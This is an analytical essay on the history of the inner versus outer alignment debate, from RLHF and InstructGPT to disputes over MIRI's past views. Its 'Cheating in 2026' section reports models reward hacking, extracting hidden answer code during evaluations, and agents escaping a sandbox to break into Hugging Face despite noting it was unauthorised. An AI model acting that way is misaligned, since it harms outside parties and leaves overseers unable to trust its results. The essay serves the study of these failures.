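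He then described a simplified path from what people want to the goal an AI ends up with, and said most of the critical work was in two connections along it. The first runs from people's values to an objective. He expected an AI would have to learn this objective because human values are too complicated to write down. The second runs from the objective to the part of the system that searches for high-scoring actions. He thought this search component contained the most neglected, tractable and important safety problems.

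He used evolution, with the example of birth control, to show why the second connection is hard, and he applied the comparison to machine learning. Someone who uses gradient descent to make a system they can't see into good at maximising some objective may get a powerful optimizer. By default, he said, they should expect its goal to correlate strongly with their objective in training but diverge sharply from it in some new environments. He thought the most important part of alignment was being able to look inside the system and check whether its internal targets match the ones that training selects for.

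This describes the inner alignment problem without using the term. In 2014 he and Fallenstein had used the example of contraception to illustrate an AI whose operators described its goal badly. By April 2017 he was using it to illustrate inner alignment, the problem it fits. He also warned that a system with a safe overall goal might contain subprocesses with their own objectives, such as making the best use of memory. This resembles Yudkowsky's example of a daemon that pursued something correlated with RAM.

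Soares gave this talk before any of the three plausible dates for progress on outer alignment. His later remark that "the lion's share" of the difficulty lies in pointing an AI at any target at all is a stronger version of the view he gave in 2017. The weaker form of the charge therefore fits him poorly. It fits a little better judging by how he divided his time, since he also spent much of the talk on objectives that leave something out.

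### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Two months after Soares's transcript appeared, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, reported a way to give an agent a goal that nobody could write down, and presented it as progress on specification. They pointed out that nobody knows how to write a reward for scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensors, and that a simple attempt will often produce behaviour that earns the reward without doing what people wanted.

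Their method is an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in a simulated world.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A neural network called the reward predictor adjusts its estimates to fit all the choices people have made so far.
4. The agent trains on the predicted reward.

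The predictor learns from choices, so it needs a rule that connects them to rewards. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards over the two clips, the rule is:

probability that a person prefers clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The probability is one half when the totals are equal and about 88% when the first is higher by 2. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 88% to about 84% and keeps a single mistaken answer from affecting the predictor too much.

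In the best-known experiment, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers gave the feedback for these new behaviours themselves. On eight standard robotics tasks that already had a reward function, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that received the real reward. On one of those tasks, human feedback worked clearly better than automatic feedback based on the real reward, apparently because the researchers had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

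The method did less well on video games. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. In a version of the Pong experiment that collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally endlessly. The predictor had captured only part of the real reward and the agent pursued that part, so this was a failure of outer alignment, as with Hibbard's recogniser of happiness. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

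June 2017 is the earliest date someone could reasonably say outer alignment had begun to look tractable. But the experiments showed only that people could convey a goal if they could recognise success when they saw it. A backflip is easy to recognise in two seconds, but the method doesn't help when a bad result looks like a good one.

Christiano had described deceptive agents inside an ideal predictor in 2016, before he had this paper's result, which counts against the idea that he turned to the new problem as soon as the old one eased. A defender of the charge could point to his post on failures that good average performance can hide, which he published in February 2018, eight months after the paper.

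### A small model that people preferred to a large one

The method took nearly five more years to have a comparable effect on general-purpose language models. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word on web pages. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and called it "misaligned". This was an outer alignment problem, and they addressed it by changing the objective.

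The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers that were used to train GPT-3 further. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to earn a high reward from the reward model. The ranking stage used about 33,000 requests, most of them from OpenAI's customers. The researchers called the result InstructGPT.

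The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Changing the objective therefore did more for users than making the model over 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time, or about 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included some examples of good answers. In tasks such as summarising, where answers should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

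InstructGPT could often follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although its training contained very few of either. Ouyang and colleagues thought it had generalised the notion of following instructions. This result also bears on inner alignment because InstructGPT, unlike the CoinRun agent, kept doing what its trainers wanted in a new setting, at least in these fairly mild tests.

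Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, not to human values in general. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked the answers about as much as those who had, which is some reassurance. But InstructGPT still accepted false premises in questions and invented facts, and it showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. Rankings also reward answers that look good to the ranker, even though those answers may not be good.

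### GPT-4

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many writers began to say that AI systems understand ordinary human intentions and mostly act on them. Barnett, for example, argued that GPT-4 showed the value identification problem was much easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested. A user could describe the rescue in Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump story and ask whether blowing up the building was an acceptable way to get the mother out. A model that could answer such questions sensibly seemed to contain much of the information that Yudkowsky had said a wish would need.

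How much this helped with outer alignment depends on how people want to use the model. GPT-4 was strong evidence that they could have a system that understands a request and carries it out. The model must meet a higher standard if its judgement is used as the reward for training a more capable system, because training searches for whatever earns a high reward and so also finds the cases the model gets wrong. Amodei and colleagues had warned in 2016 that a learned reward is open to hacking if it is far too high anywhere in a large space of possibilities. A model that correctly judges nearly every answer people would naturally write could still fail as a reward.

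This makes 2023 the best date for the change in opinion and 2017 the best date for the method behind it. Someone who argues for the charge can choose either date, but if they choose 2023, the supposed cause comes almost four years after the 2019 paper.

### Cheating in 2026

By 2026, AI systems worked for hours at a time on tasks such as writing software, and developers often used automatic graders to decide whether the systems had succeeded. Reward hacking was common in this setting. In its technical report on a security incident that July, OpenAI wrote that reward hacking was present in all current frontier language models.

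METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported in June on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. By cheating, METR meant exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with these attempts:

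| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They also show how much can depend on the definition of success, since the same behaviour looks more than 20 times as capable under one rule as under another. METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, too. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR states that this did not change its conclusions.)

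The July incident was far more serious. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI then reviewed its training records and found that similar behaviour had earned rewards during training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI reported that it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had seen, but that it is difficult to separate reward hacks from acceptable shortcuts in training, because users often want a clever shortcut.

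Success at specifying goals was therefore uneven. Developers could get a model to understand and follow most ordinary requests, but for long, difficult tasks they could not reliably write a grader that rewarded only honest work.

### Which kind of failure is it?

The copying resulted from a flawed objective. The grader rewarded a copy, and the agent supplied one, much as Eurisko's rule received credit for other rules' discoveries. A perfect inner alignment technique would not have helped, because it would have made the agent pursue this reward even more faithfully.

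The agents' behavior during the test is harder to classify. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. But some had read a published description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. In many cases, this led them to keep trying to break into Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's own grader made no such check, so the extra effort could not improve their scores.

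The agents may have wanted a high score and been wrong about how to get it. That would be a mistaken plan for reaching the goal that training had rewarded, and so still an outer failure. Or they may have learned to satisfy whatever grader they imagined, whether or not it existed, which would be a failure of inner alignment in the wide sense. Both explanations predict the same behaviour here. Giving agents convincing evidence of how the real grader works, and seeing whether they change course, might show which is right.

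Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised and then carried on, while others recognised the same thing and refused to take part. A failure to understand what people wanted therefore does not explain this behaviour well. Bensinger argued in 2013 that an AI may know what its makers meant without acting on it, and these agents are a real, though much weaker, example.

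In METR's cases, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol cheated because training had rewarded cheating or despite a reward that discouraged it, because METR's post doesn't describe the training records needed to find out. The CoinRun researchers could answer this question at once because they had written the only reward. A commercial model learns from human rankings and many different graders, some of which may reward a shortcut that others punish. If so, there is no single objective to compare its goal with. A model that cheats only when a grader is likely to miss it may look as though it has a hidden goal of its own, when it has learned what its graders collectively rewarded.

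OpenAI has responded in part by changing the objective. It is making more use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded, and that reward it for stopping when a task turns out to be impossible. These changes may well reduce cheating, but if later models misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It wrote that ordinary testing before release cannot settle whether they had, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems. METR found the open cheating of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train models on what they write in their reasoning, since such training could teach them to conceal their intentions.

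## Versions of the charge and the replies to them, 2019 to 2026

The full charge combines several weaker claims that critics published separately. Some observed that the arguments for AI risk had changed. Barnett argued that one part of the alignment problem had become easier and that MIRI's researchers should acknowledge it. Others doubted that people were being candid about what they used to believe, or warned that a field whose reasons change while its conclusion stays the same may be reasoning backwards. None of these critics claimed that anyone introduced inner alignment to keep the estimated risk high.

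### New arguments for an old worry

Adamczewski published *A shift in arguments for AI risk* on 25 May 2019, shortly before Hubinger and colleagues' paper. He took Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the standard early argument for worrying about AI. In that argument, the danger comes from a failure of alignment, superintelligent AI probably arrives through a sudden jump in ability, and an existential catastrophe is likely. The sudden jump supports much of the rest, because it explains how a single AI could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and why people couldn't solve alignment by trial and error.

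Adamczewski wrote that by 2019, prominent arguments had dropped some of these features. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace still worried about alignment but no longer assumed a sudden jump. Others worried about misuse of AI, wars between great powers, or competition that wears away human values. These arguments were generally less detailed than the early ones, and it wasn't always clear which of them motivated people.

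This resembles the pattern in the charge, but the premise that people gave up was the sudden jump, not the difficulty of specifying goals. Adamczewski's summary of his essay does not mention inner alignment. The conclusion also weakened along with the premises. Adamczewski thought the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential, and that Christiano and Grace seemed to leave open whether the risks they described were. People who mainly wanted to keep the estimated risk high would have had little reason to weaken the conclusion.

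One commenter suggested that the field's membership had changed more than anyone's opinions. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was bad people using AI, but nobody then counted them as part of the AI safety community. If the community later included them, its typical argument would change even if nobody had changed their mind.

Ben Garfinkel, another sceptic about the classic arguments, did discuss inner alignment in a 2020 podcast interview. He thought AI would probably improve gradually, which would give people a much better chance to correct problems as they came up. He expected that making AI systems capable and giving them the right goals would go together. He also argued that even if many possible AI designs would be destructive, engineers are not necessarily likely to end up with one.

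Garfinkel treated mesa-optimization as a much newer argument that nobody had yet worked out well enough. He thought a system might learn the wrong goal because it was not sophisticated enough to represent the right one, in which case more training might fix the problem. This could well be true of some systems, but more training would not help where two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, as in the example of the button and the lamp.

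In an online discussion of the interview, Garfinkel said that most established safety researchers now had a rather different picture of the risk from the one in *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's classic essays. He said they mostly agreed with him about the problems he raised with the classic arguments. Arguments that emphasise mesa-optimization seemed to him to have become more influential among these researchers, while the classic arguments were more prominent outside the core of the field. He cautioned that the researchers he had spoken to were not a random sample.

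Garfinkel's remarks are good evidence that inner alignment gained influence as older arguments lost it, but not that this happened for the reason the charge requires. He did not say that researchers had abandoned the classic arguments because specifying goals had become easy, and in 2020 InstructGPT was still two years away. The researchers' ready agreement with him is also hard to interpret. People determined to defend a conclusion usually defend the arguments for it too, but giving up one argument is easier when another is available.

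The new argument had more influence than its written defence justified. A newsletter writer who summarized the interview called mesa-optimization the best current case for AI risk. A reader asked where anyone had made that case, apart from the 2019 paper, and quoted Rohin Shah's opinion that it was "not yet clear whether mesa optimizers will actually arise in practice". The writer replied, "Oh man, I wish", and offered the comparison with evolution as the clearest statement available. The writer would still have been quite worried about the balance of power even if every AI had exactly the goals people wanted.

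### Two problems, of which one became easier

Barnett's 2023 essay on what MIRI's researchers used to find hard is the most careful published version of the criticism. His argument, put in steps, is:

1. MIRI's researchers described two difficulties. One was to specify a function that ranks outcomes as people would, and the other was to get an AI to care about maximizing that function.
2. An AI that merely understands human values does not solve the first problem, because it might lie about them or say nothing. People need judgements that they can see and use.
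3. The function needs to be only about as good as the judgement of an ordinary person. In the story of the Outcome Pump, Yudkowsky wrote that a finite description would cover "all the judgments you would make".
4. GPT-4 comes close to this standard. It usually gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and does what its user intends, and later models will do better.
5. The first problem is therefore easier than MIRI's researchers suggested, and they should be somewhat more optimistic about alignment than they were.

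Barnett's evidence for the first step includes the 2016 and 2017 talks, which discussed badly specified goals at length. He also quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

Barnett also agreed that MIRI's researchers had never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, and that they had generally said getting an AI to care about those values was an extra difficulty. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment as a whole is easy. He considered inner alignment unsolved and described it as apparently the hard part. He rejected only the claim that MIRI's researchers had always thought it was the *only* hard part. If they had been describing the extra difficulty all along, nobody introduced it later as a replacement, so Barnett's own essay contradicts the strong version of the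 charge.

He also guessed at an innocent reason for the old emphasis, which was that MIRI's researchers had expected AI to master ordinary language only just before it reached human level in general, too late to use that ability to specify goals. Bensinger confirmed part of this, saying that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. But he denied that they had ever thought alignment was hard largely because AI was bad at language, and pointed out that MIRI's 2014 research agenda contradicted that reading.

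### Predicting what people want and wanting it

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He distinguished getting something into an AI's predictions from getting it into its preferences, and insisted that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about preferences. He wrote that better predictions help, but only as better ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. He argued that the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes it harder and more dangerous to get the right thing into an AI's preferences, a step that is already unreliable.

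Barnett objected that he had never said MIRI expected AI to be bad at understanding people, and he added a note to the essay saying that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had all misread him on this. Lauro Langosco, who led the CoinRun study, thought the misreading was not so bad. He took Barnett to be still saying that MIRI had not expected an AI to both understand human values and report them honestly, and he thought that claim was about as mistaken as the one Barnett denied making.

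After Barnett explained the distinction again, Bensinger said he understood it better but didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. Barnett answered with an Arbital passage that he assumed Yudkowsky had written. It describes a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value". The passage says that having this function "probably solves the whole problem", and that as of 2017 no formal proposal for one part of the approach had survived criticism.

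This is strong evidence that the first problem mattered to someone at MIRI in 2017, but it is weaker than it looks. The passage opens with the central problem of value identification, so "the whole problem" may mean only that. It is also unclear how good the function has to be. Barnett acknowledged that Yudkowsky might have wanted something far better than ordinary human judgement, in which case GPT-4 would fall short. He thought survival did not require such a high standard, and cited Yudkowsky's later statement that he would settle for an AI that almost certainly doesn't kill everyone.

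John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, tried to restate MIRI's view in his own words. He argued that people's answers to moral questions are not the same thing as their values, so an AI that optimizes hard for good answers will find outcomes where the two differ. He thought Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger would have accepted his summary about as readily in 2016 as in 2023. But he admitted that none of them, himself included, had ever explained these ideas very clearly. He wrote that most of the historical arguments were attempts to squeeze the ideas into "leaky analogies".

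If Wentworth is right, MIRI's researchers were consistent, but outsiders could hardly have known it because they had only the analogies to judge from. Barnett pointed out that Wentworth's estimate of what three people would have thought seven years earlier is impossible to check, and preferred to rely on what the three had written.

### Why caring might be harder to train

The disagreement about history soon became one about inner alignment itself. Bensinger argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI that badly misunderstands human psychology will probably reason badly about other subjects too, so training for general ability tends to correct the misunderstanding. But an AI that doesn't value human welfare may be just as good at astrophysics or economics as one that does.

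A critic replied that training corrects an AI on whatever its developers decide to measure. If half of the training examples reward the AI for doing the right thing, training will penalize bad conduct as much as false beliefs. The critic therefore saw no general reason for an AI to learn facts more reliably than values.

Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose developers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. The AI instead acquires the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible, and believes the best way to achieve this is to maximise diamonds for now. It behaves in training just as the AI the developers wanted would, so training doesn't select against it. The critic was not convinced, arguing that training can correct an AI's mistakes even as they become subtler, and that the developers control every adjustment to the network, so they need not reinforce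 any drive they don't want.

More detailed feedback can separate two goals only if they lead to different behaviour, so it doesn't directly answer Bensinger's example. But his example assumes that training has already produced an AI with an unrelated goal and a reason to hide it, and the critic was disputing that assumption. Bensinger's argument shows that training could fail to detect such an AI, but it doesn't show that training is likely to create one.

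Another critic asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not have them. This critic wrote that people often dismissed improvements in language models' behaviour on the grounds that the models didn't really care, without saying what evidence would show that they did. The complaint is fair, because if no behaviour could ever count as evidence that an AI cares, no progress could remove the inner alignment objection.

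At least one commenter on MIRI's side, VojtaKovarik, did name evidence that would change their mind. VojtaKovarik agreed that current language models care about people's preferences, but said the aim had always been to get powerful AI systems to care about them robustly. One example of such evidence was a language model with no extra filters on its inputs or outputs that users still could not trick into breaking its rules.

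### Calling GPT and calling a stranger

One commenter summarized the dispute as two lines of imaginary dialogue, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. In it, MIRI's side says that human values are a small target, so an AI won't come to care about them by chance. Barnett's side replies that a very short program can now point to the target by calling GPT and asking it what is good.

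A defender of MIRI's position answered that a program could also "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever picks up. That instruction is also short, but nobody thinks it solves part of the alignment problem. To justify optimism, Barnett's side would have to name something that GPT-4 makes possible and a telephone doesn't.

The critics replied that the stranger on the telephone knows nothing about the decision, couldn't take in all the relevant facts, and thinks far more slowly than the AI. They said a language model built into the AI would have none of these limitations, because it could share the AI's knowledge and follow its reasoning at every step. In one critic's account, the old picture was that people would assemble an AGI from parts that knew nothing about human values, and it would work out those values only once it was running, too late for anyone to build them in. On the new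 picture, people start with parts that already understand human values and can point to those values directly. The critic admitted that this was hard with existing methods, because researchers can't yet inspect or steer these models well enough.

This shows why a language model would be a better adviser than a stranger, but not that an AI trained on the adviser's verdicts would adopt them as its own goal. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, pressed Barnett on this gap, asking whether the plan was to have a model judge whether outcomes were good, use its judgements as the reward for training an agent, and assume a solution to inner alignment. Barnett said that this was basically his proposal, and he put the chance that the general strategy would work to his own satisfaction at above 50%.

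Kokotajlo took solving inner alignment to mean training an AI to have the intended objectives so robustly that it keeps them in very unfamiliar situations. This sounded to him like "basically the whole alignment problem". Barnett had split the problem in two and argued that one part had become easier, but Kokotajlo thought the other part contained nearly everything. Langosco similarly asked for an example of how the full problem had become easier now that GPT-4 could report on human values. One reader suggested that a model could supervise another AI's training much faster, and for much longer, than any human could. That is an advantage, but it comes from having more feedback, which helps most with the inner alignment failures that varied training can fix.

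### The cauldron again

Readers also argued about what MIRI had meant by the story of the enchanted broom. One critic remembered MIRI saying repeatedly that nobody knew how to direct a general-purpose AI to do a simple, everyday task without the AI wanting to take over the world. The critic regarded GPT-4 as roughly an AGI and thought its ordinary helpfulness should greatly surprise anyone who had held that view.

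Bensinger had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares on the main write-ups that used the bucket example. He said it illustrated a gap in the theory of rational agents, because it is bizarrely hard to formally describe an optimizer that fills a bucket without major side effects. They had not thought it crucial whether a real neural network could fill a bucket. After seeing how much confusion the example caused, he was inclined to prefer the one about putting a strawberry on a plate.

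Another reader said that MIRI had always seemed to pay attention to both problems, but disproportionately to outer alignment. Bensinger largely agreed. "In retrospect", he wrote, "we should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment". He explained that MIRI had left inner alignment out of its introduction to corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of correction and shutdown, because illustrating that problem did not require it.

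This is the most significant admission on MIRI's side. A person who helped write the organisation's public explanations agreed that they gave inner alignment less prominence than he later thought it deserved. This supports the claim that the emphasis changed, but an author who leaves out a complication to keep an introduction simple has not necessarily changed his mind about its importance.

Yudkowsky gave another reason for a change of emphasis when a critic pressed him on how much he had learned from recent AI. He wrote that the success of deep learning was "a huge update against alignment success" because deep learning is so opaque. He counted the central role of language models as a small update in the other direction, because people might find a way to make an AI think in readable sentences. His explanation is plausible, since a designer who wrote an AI's goal by hand would at least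 know where to find it, though a critic could still suspect someone who finds that the news is bad on balance. He also doubted that people would want to put an AI's model of human moral talk in charge of the future, and thought they should give an AI goals such as having little impact on the world. Another commenter replied that people write about those goals too, so language models can learn them from the same text.

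### What the essay of 2007 was about

The argument resumed over a note that Yudkowsky added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024. He wrote that the essay was about how complex human values are, not about whether a superintelligence could understand them. Barnett replied that he did not dispute the essay's exact thesis, and that the story was a parable and could hardly be false. But many people had long treated it as part of the explanation of why alignment is hard, and he was criticising that use. He also rejected the complaint that "outer alignment" was an anachronistic label for a 2007 essay, since he was using the term to describe the problem in the story and not suggesting that Yudkowsky had known the term at the time.

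A commenter then set out two ways in which the complexity of human values could make alignment hard. On the reading attributed to Barnett, complex values are hard to point to, so getting an AI to pursue them takes a lot of work. GPT-4 is clearly relevant to this argument because it makes human values easier to point to. On the other reading, the process that gives an AI its goals will favour simple ones unless people know how to steer it. Human values are not simple, and people don't know how to steer the process, so an AI is unlikely to end up with those values. This argument would stand even if people could describe their values perfectly.

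Another commenter replied that the second argument hardly needs complexity at all. Suppose that it takes N bits to specify a goal and that the process sets each bit at random. The chance of getting exactly that goal is then:

1/2^N

The chance is about 1 in 10^301 for a goal of 1,000 bits and about 1 in 10^30 for a much simpler goal of 100 bits. Both are negligible, so the argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that people can't steer the goal. Complexity would matter more if developers could control most of a goal but had to leave the rest to chance.

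This commenter agreed with Barnett that machines could now compute remarkably good specifications of human values. The commenter thought the main remaining difficulty, if there was one, was "getting the function to play the role of the AGI values". The defender of the second argument agreed that this was the problem. Their views on AI were therefore quite close, since both placed the remaining difficulty in inner alignment, but they disagreed about how much the complexity of human values had ever had to do with it.

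In the discussion of Barnett's essay, one commenter made the related point that what matters is how complicated a goal is for a system that already has a good model of the world. A system that has learned about human values from text needs only a short pointer to them. But other goals will have short pointers too, so the question is which goal is simplest among those that do well in training. This is a more precise version of the question about CoinRun, where "go right" was apparently easier to learn than "get the coin".

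Another reader, looking back on the dispute, thought Barnett had noticed a real change of mind that went well beyond MIRI. According to this reader, people in 2007 thought it would be impossible to extract even approximate human values safely into a convenient form, and by 2023 they had learned that a language model could do it. The reader found it implausible to deny that *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* was a parable about AI, and complained that the defensive readings made the young Yudkowsky look like a bad writer who attracted bad readers.

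This reader suggested that people in middle age may find it hard to recall how much their views changed in their twenties and thirties, and did not suspect dishonesty. People can also forget that they had an idea early. By 2026, Wei Dai had largely forgotten that he compared evolution with AI in 2003. The case for doom also has no standard text, as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complained in 2025, and an argument spread over many essays can change without even its supporters noticing exactly when.

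### The accusation of selective memory

Nathan Barnard (2023) had been harsher in a thread on 18 April, before Barnett's essay. He found it "kind of bizarre" (spelling corrected) that people now said the real argument had always been about getting an AI to care, not about whether it could understand people. He allowed that they might always have thought *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was a bad paper. But he said anyone whom the paper had convinced should take notice, because it now seemed very likely that a robot controlled by a GPT model could clean a room without killing a baby.

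Barnard thought it completely reasonable to worry about inner alignment, or about how people can supervise AI systems that do more than people can check. But he called it disingenuous to claim that language models gave nobody a reason to worry less about an important class of problems. He exempted anyone who had always said that those problems were not the real ones. But he recalled that when DeepMind published a post on specification gaming, its term for reward hacking, the AI safety community had not responded that DeepMind clearly misunderstood the problem.

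That silence is weak evidence of what people believed. Someone who thinks two problems are serious will welcome a good explanation of either, and has no reason to object that it leaves out the other. The accusation is also strongest against a single person who said one thing in 2016 and another in 2023. Barnard was talking about a community, and the people in it who had found *Concrete Problems* convincing may have been largely different from those who said that caring was always the issue.

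One reply praised the thread but said that MIRI and Yudkowsky had "(purportedly)" focused on inner alignment from the beginning. Its author knew of no public evidence earlier than some 2017 posts on the Alignment Forum. That date is too late, because Christiano published his argument about agents inside a predictor in 2016, and Yudkowsky's page on daemons probably appeared the same year. But "from the beginning" is too generous to Yudkowsky, who in 2001 dismissed the idea that a subgoal could take over an AI.

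### A warning about motives

The remark closest to the claim about motive predates all of this. Richard Ngo wrote *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* in January 2019, after a conference where people gave such different reasons for worrying about AI that he counted at least six separate arguments. He wrote that if a field's conclusions stay the same while its reasons for them change, "that's a warning sign for motivated cognition", especially when people consider those conclusions socially important. He also regarded the number of arguments as weak evidence that they were not very good.

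One of Ngo's six arguments, the "target loading problem", described inner alignment in the wide sense five months before the paper that named it. He argued that even if people knew exactly what they wanted a superintelligent agent to do, they would not know how to make one that tried to do it. He illustrated this with the comparison to evolution. He added that people can give a neural network only a finite number of examples with rewards, and the network may extrapolate from them in ways no human would. He described the problem as a more general version of the "inner optimiser problem" and thanked Soares for explaining the distinction and arguing for its importance.

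Ngo immediately cautioned against reading too much into the variety of arguments, using nuclear weapons as a comparison. Before anyone had built one, people could have worried that someone would use one deliberately or set one off by accident, that the chain reaction would be much larger than expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics. A movement against nuclear weapons in the 1930s might have been just as divided about its reasons, but its overall concern would have been valid.

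In the comments on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, an early advocate of AI safety, probably Wei Dai, called the remark about motivated cognition unfair if it applied to people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The commenter wrote that many of the supposedly newer arguments had appeared in early discussions, but nobody had written them up as clearly or given them as much emphasis. Ngo apologised and said he had meant to assess the field as a whole. The published text accordingly refers to "the conclusions of a field" rather than "your conclusions", the phrase the commenter had quoted.

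Ngo then listed the changes he had in mind, warning that he was a newcomer. The first was that there was "now much more concern" about the target loading problem and inner optimisers. He offered three possible explanations for the changes. New people might have joined because of the original arguments, then come to disagree with them and developed their own. Some of the original advocates might have changed their minds. Or readers might have misunderstood the original advocates, or the advocates might have overemphasised some of their beliefs, so that only the emphasis had changed. Ngo would have been surprised if any one explanation accounted for most of the changes, and he thought none of them reflected badly on anyone.

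Both sides of the later dispute could find support in this list, though it does not include bad faith. Garfinkel's account of researchers who had lost interest in the classic arguments fits either newcomers bringing new arguments or old advocates changing their minds. Bensinger's admission fits a change of emphasis.

Ngo thought that new arguments from newcomers, or changes of mind among the original advocates, would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. A commenter disagreed, arguing that even a field with a real problem will see some of both, so they count as evidence only if there are more than one would expect in such a field. Ngo replied that he had found more than he expected, which lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good".

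A calculation with invented numbers shows how small the effect might be. Suppose someone is 80% confident that a field's problem is important, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that arguments change this much in 60% of fields with an important problem and in 80% of fields without one. The new odds are 4 × 0.6 to 1 × 0.8, or 3 to 1, so the person's confidence drops from 80% to 75%. If such changes were equally common in both kinds of field, the person's confidence would stay at 80%.

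Ngo wrote before InstructGPT and GPT-4, and the first of his six arguments still included the claim that nobody could write down a precise description of human values. He did not suggest that inner alignment had become more prominent because outer alignment had become easier. In a later note on the post, he said he now considered most of its central arguments, including target loading, to be "different facets of one core argument" about creating a species more intelligent than our own.
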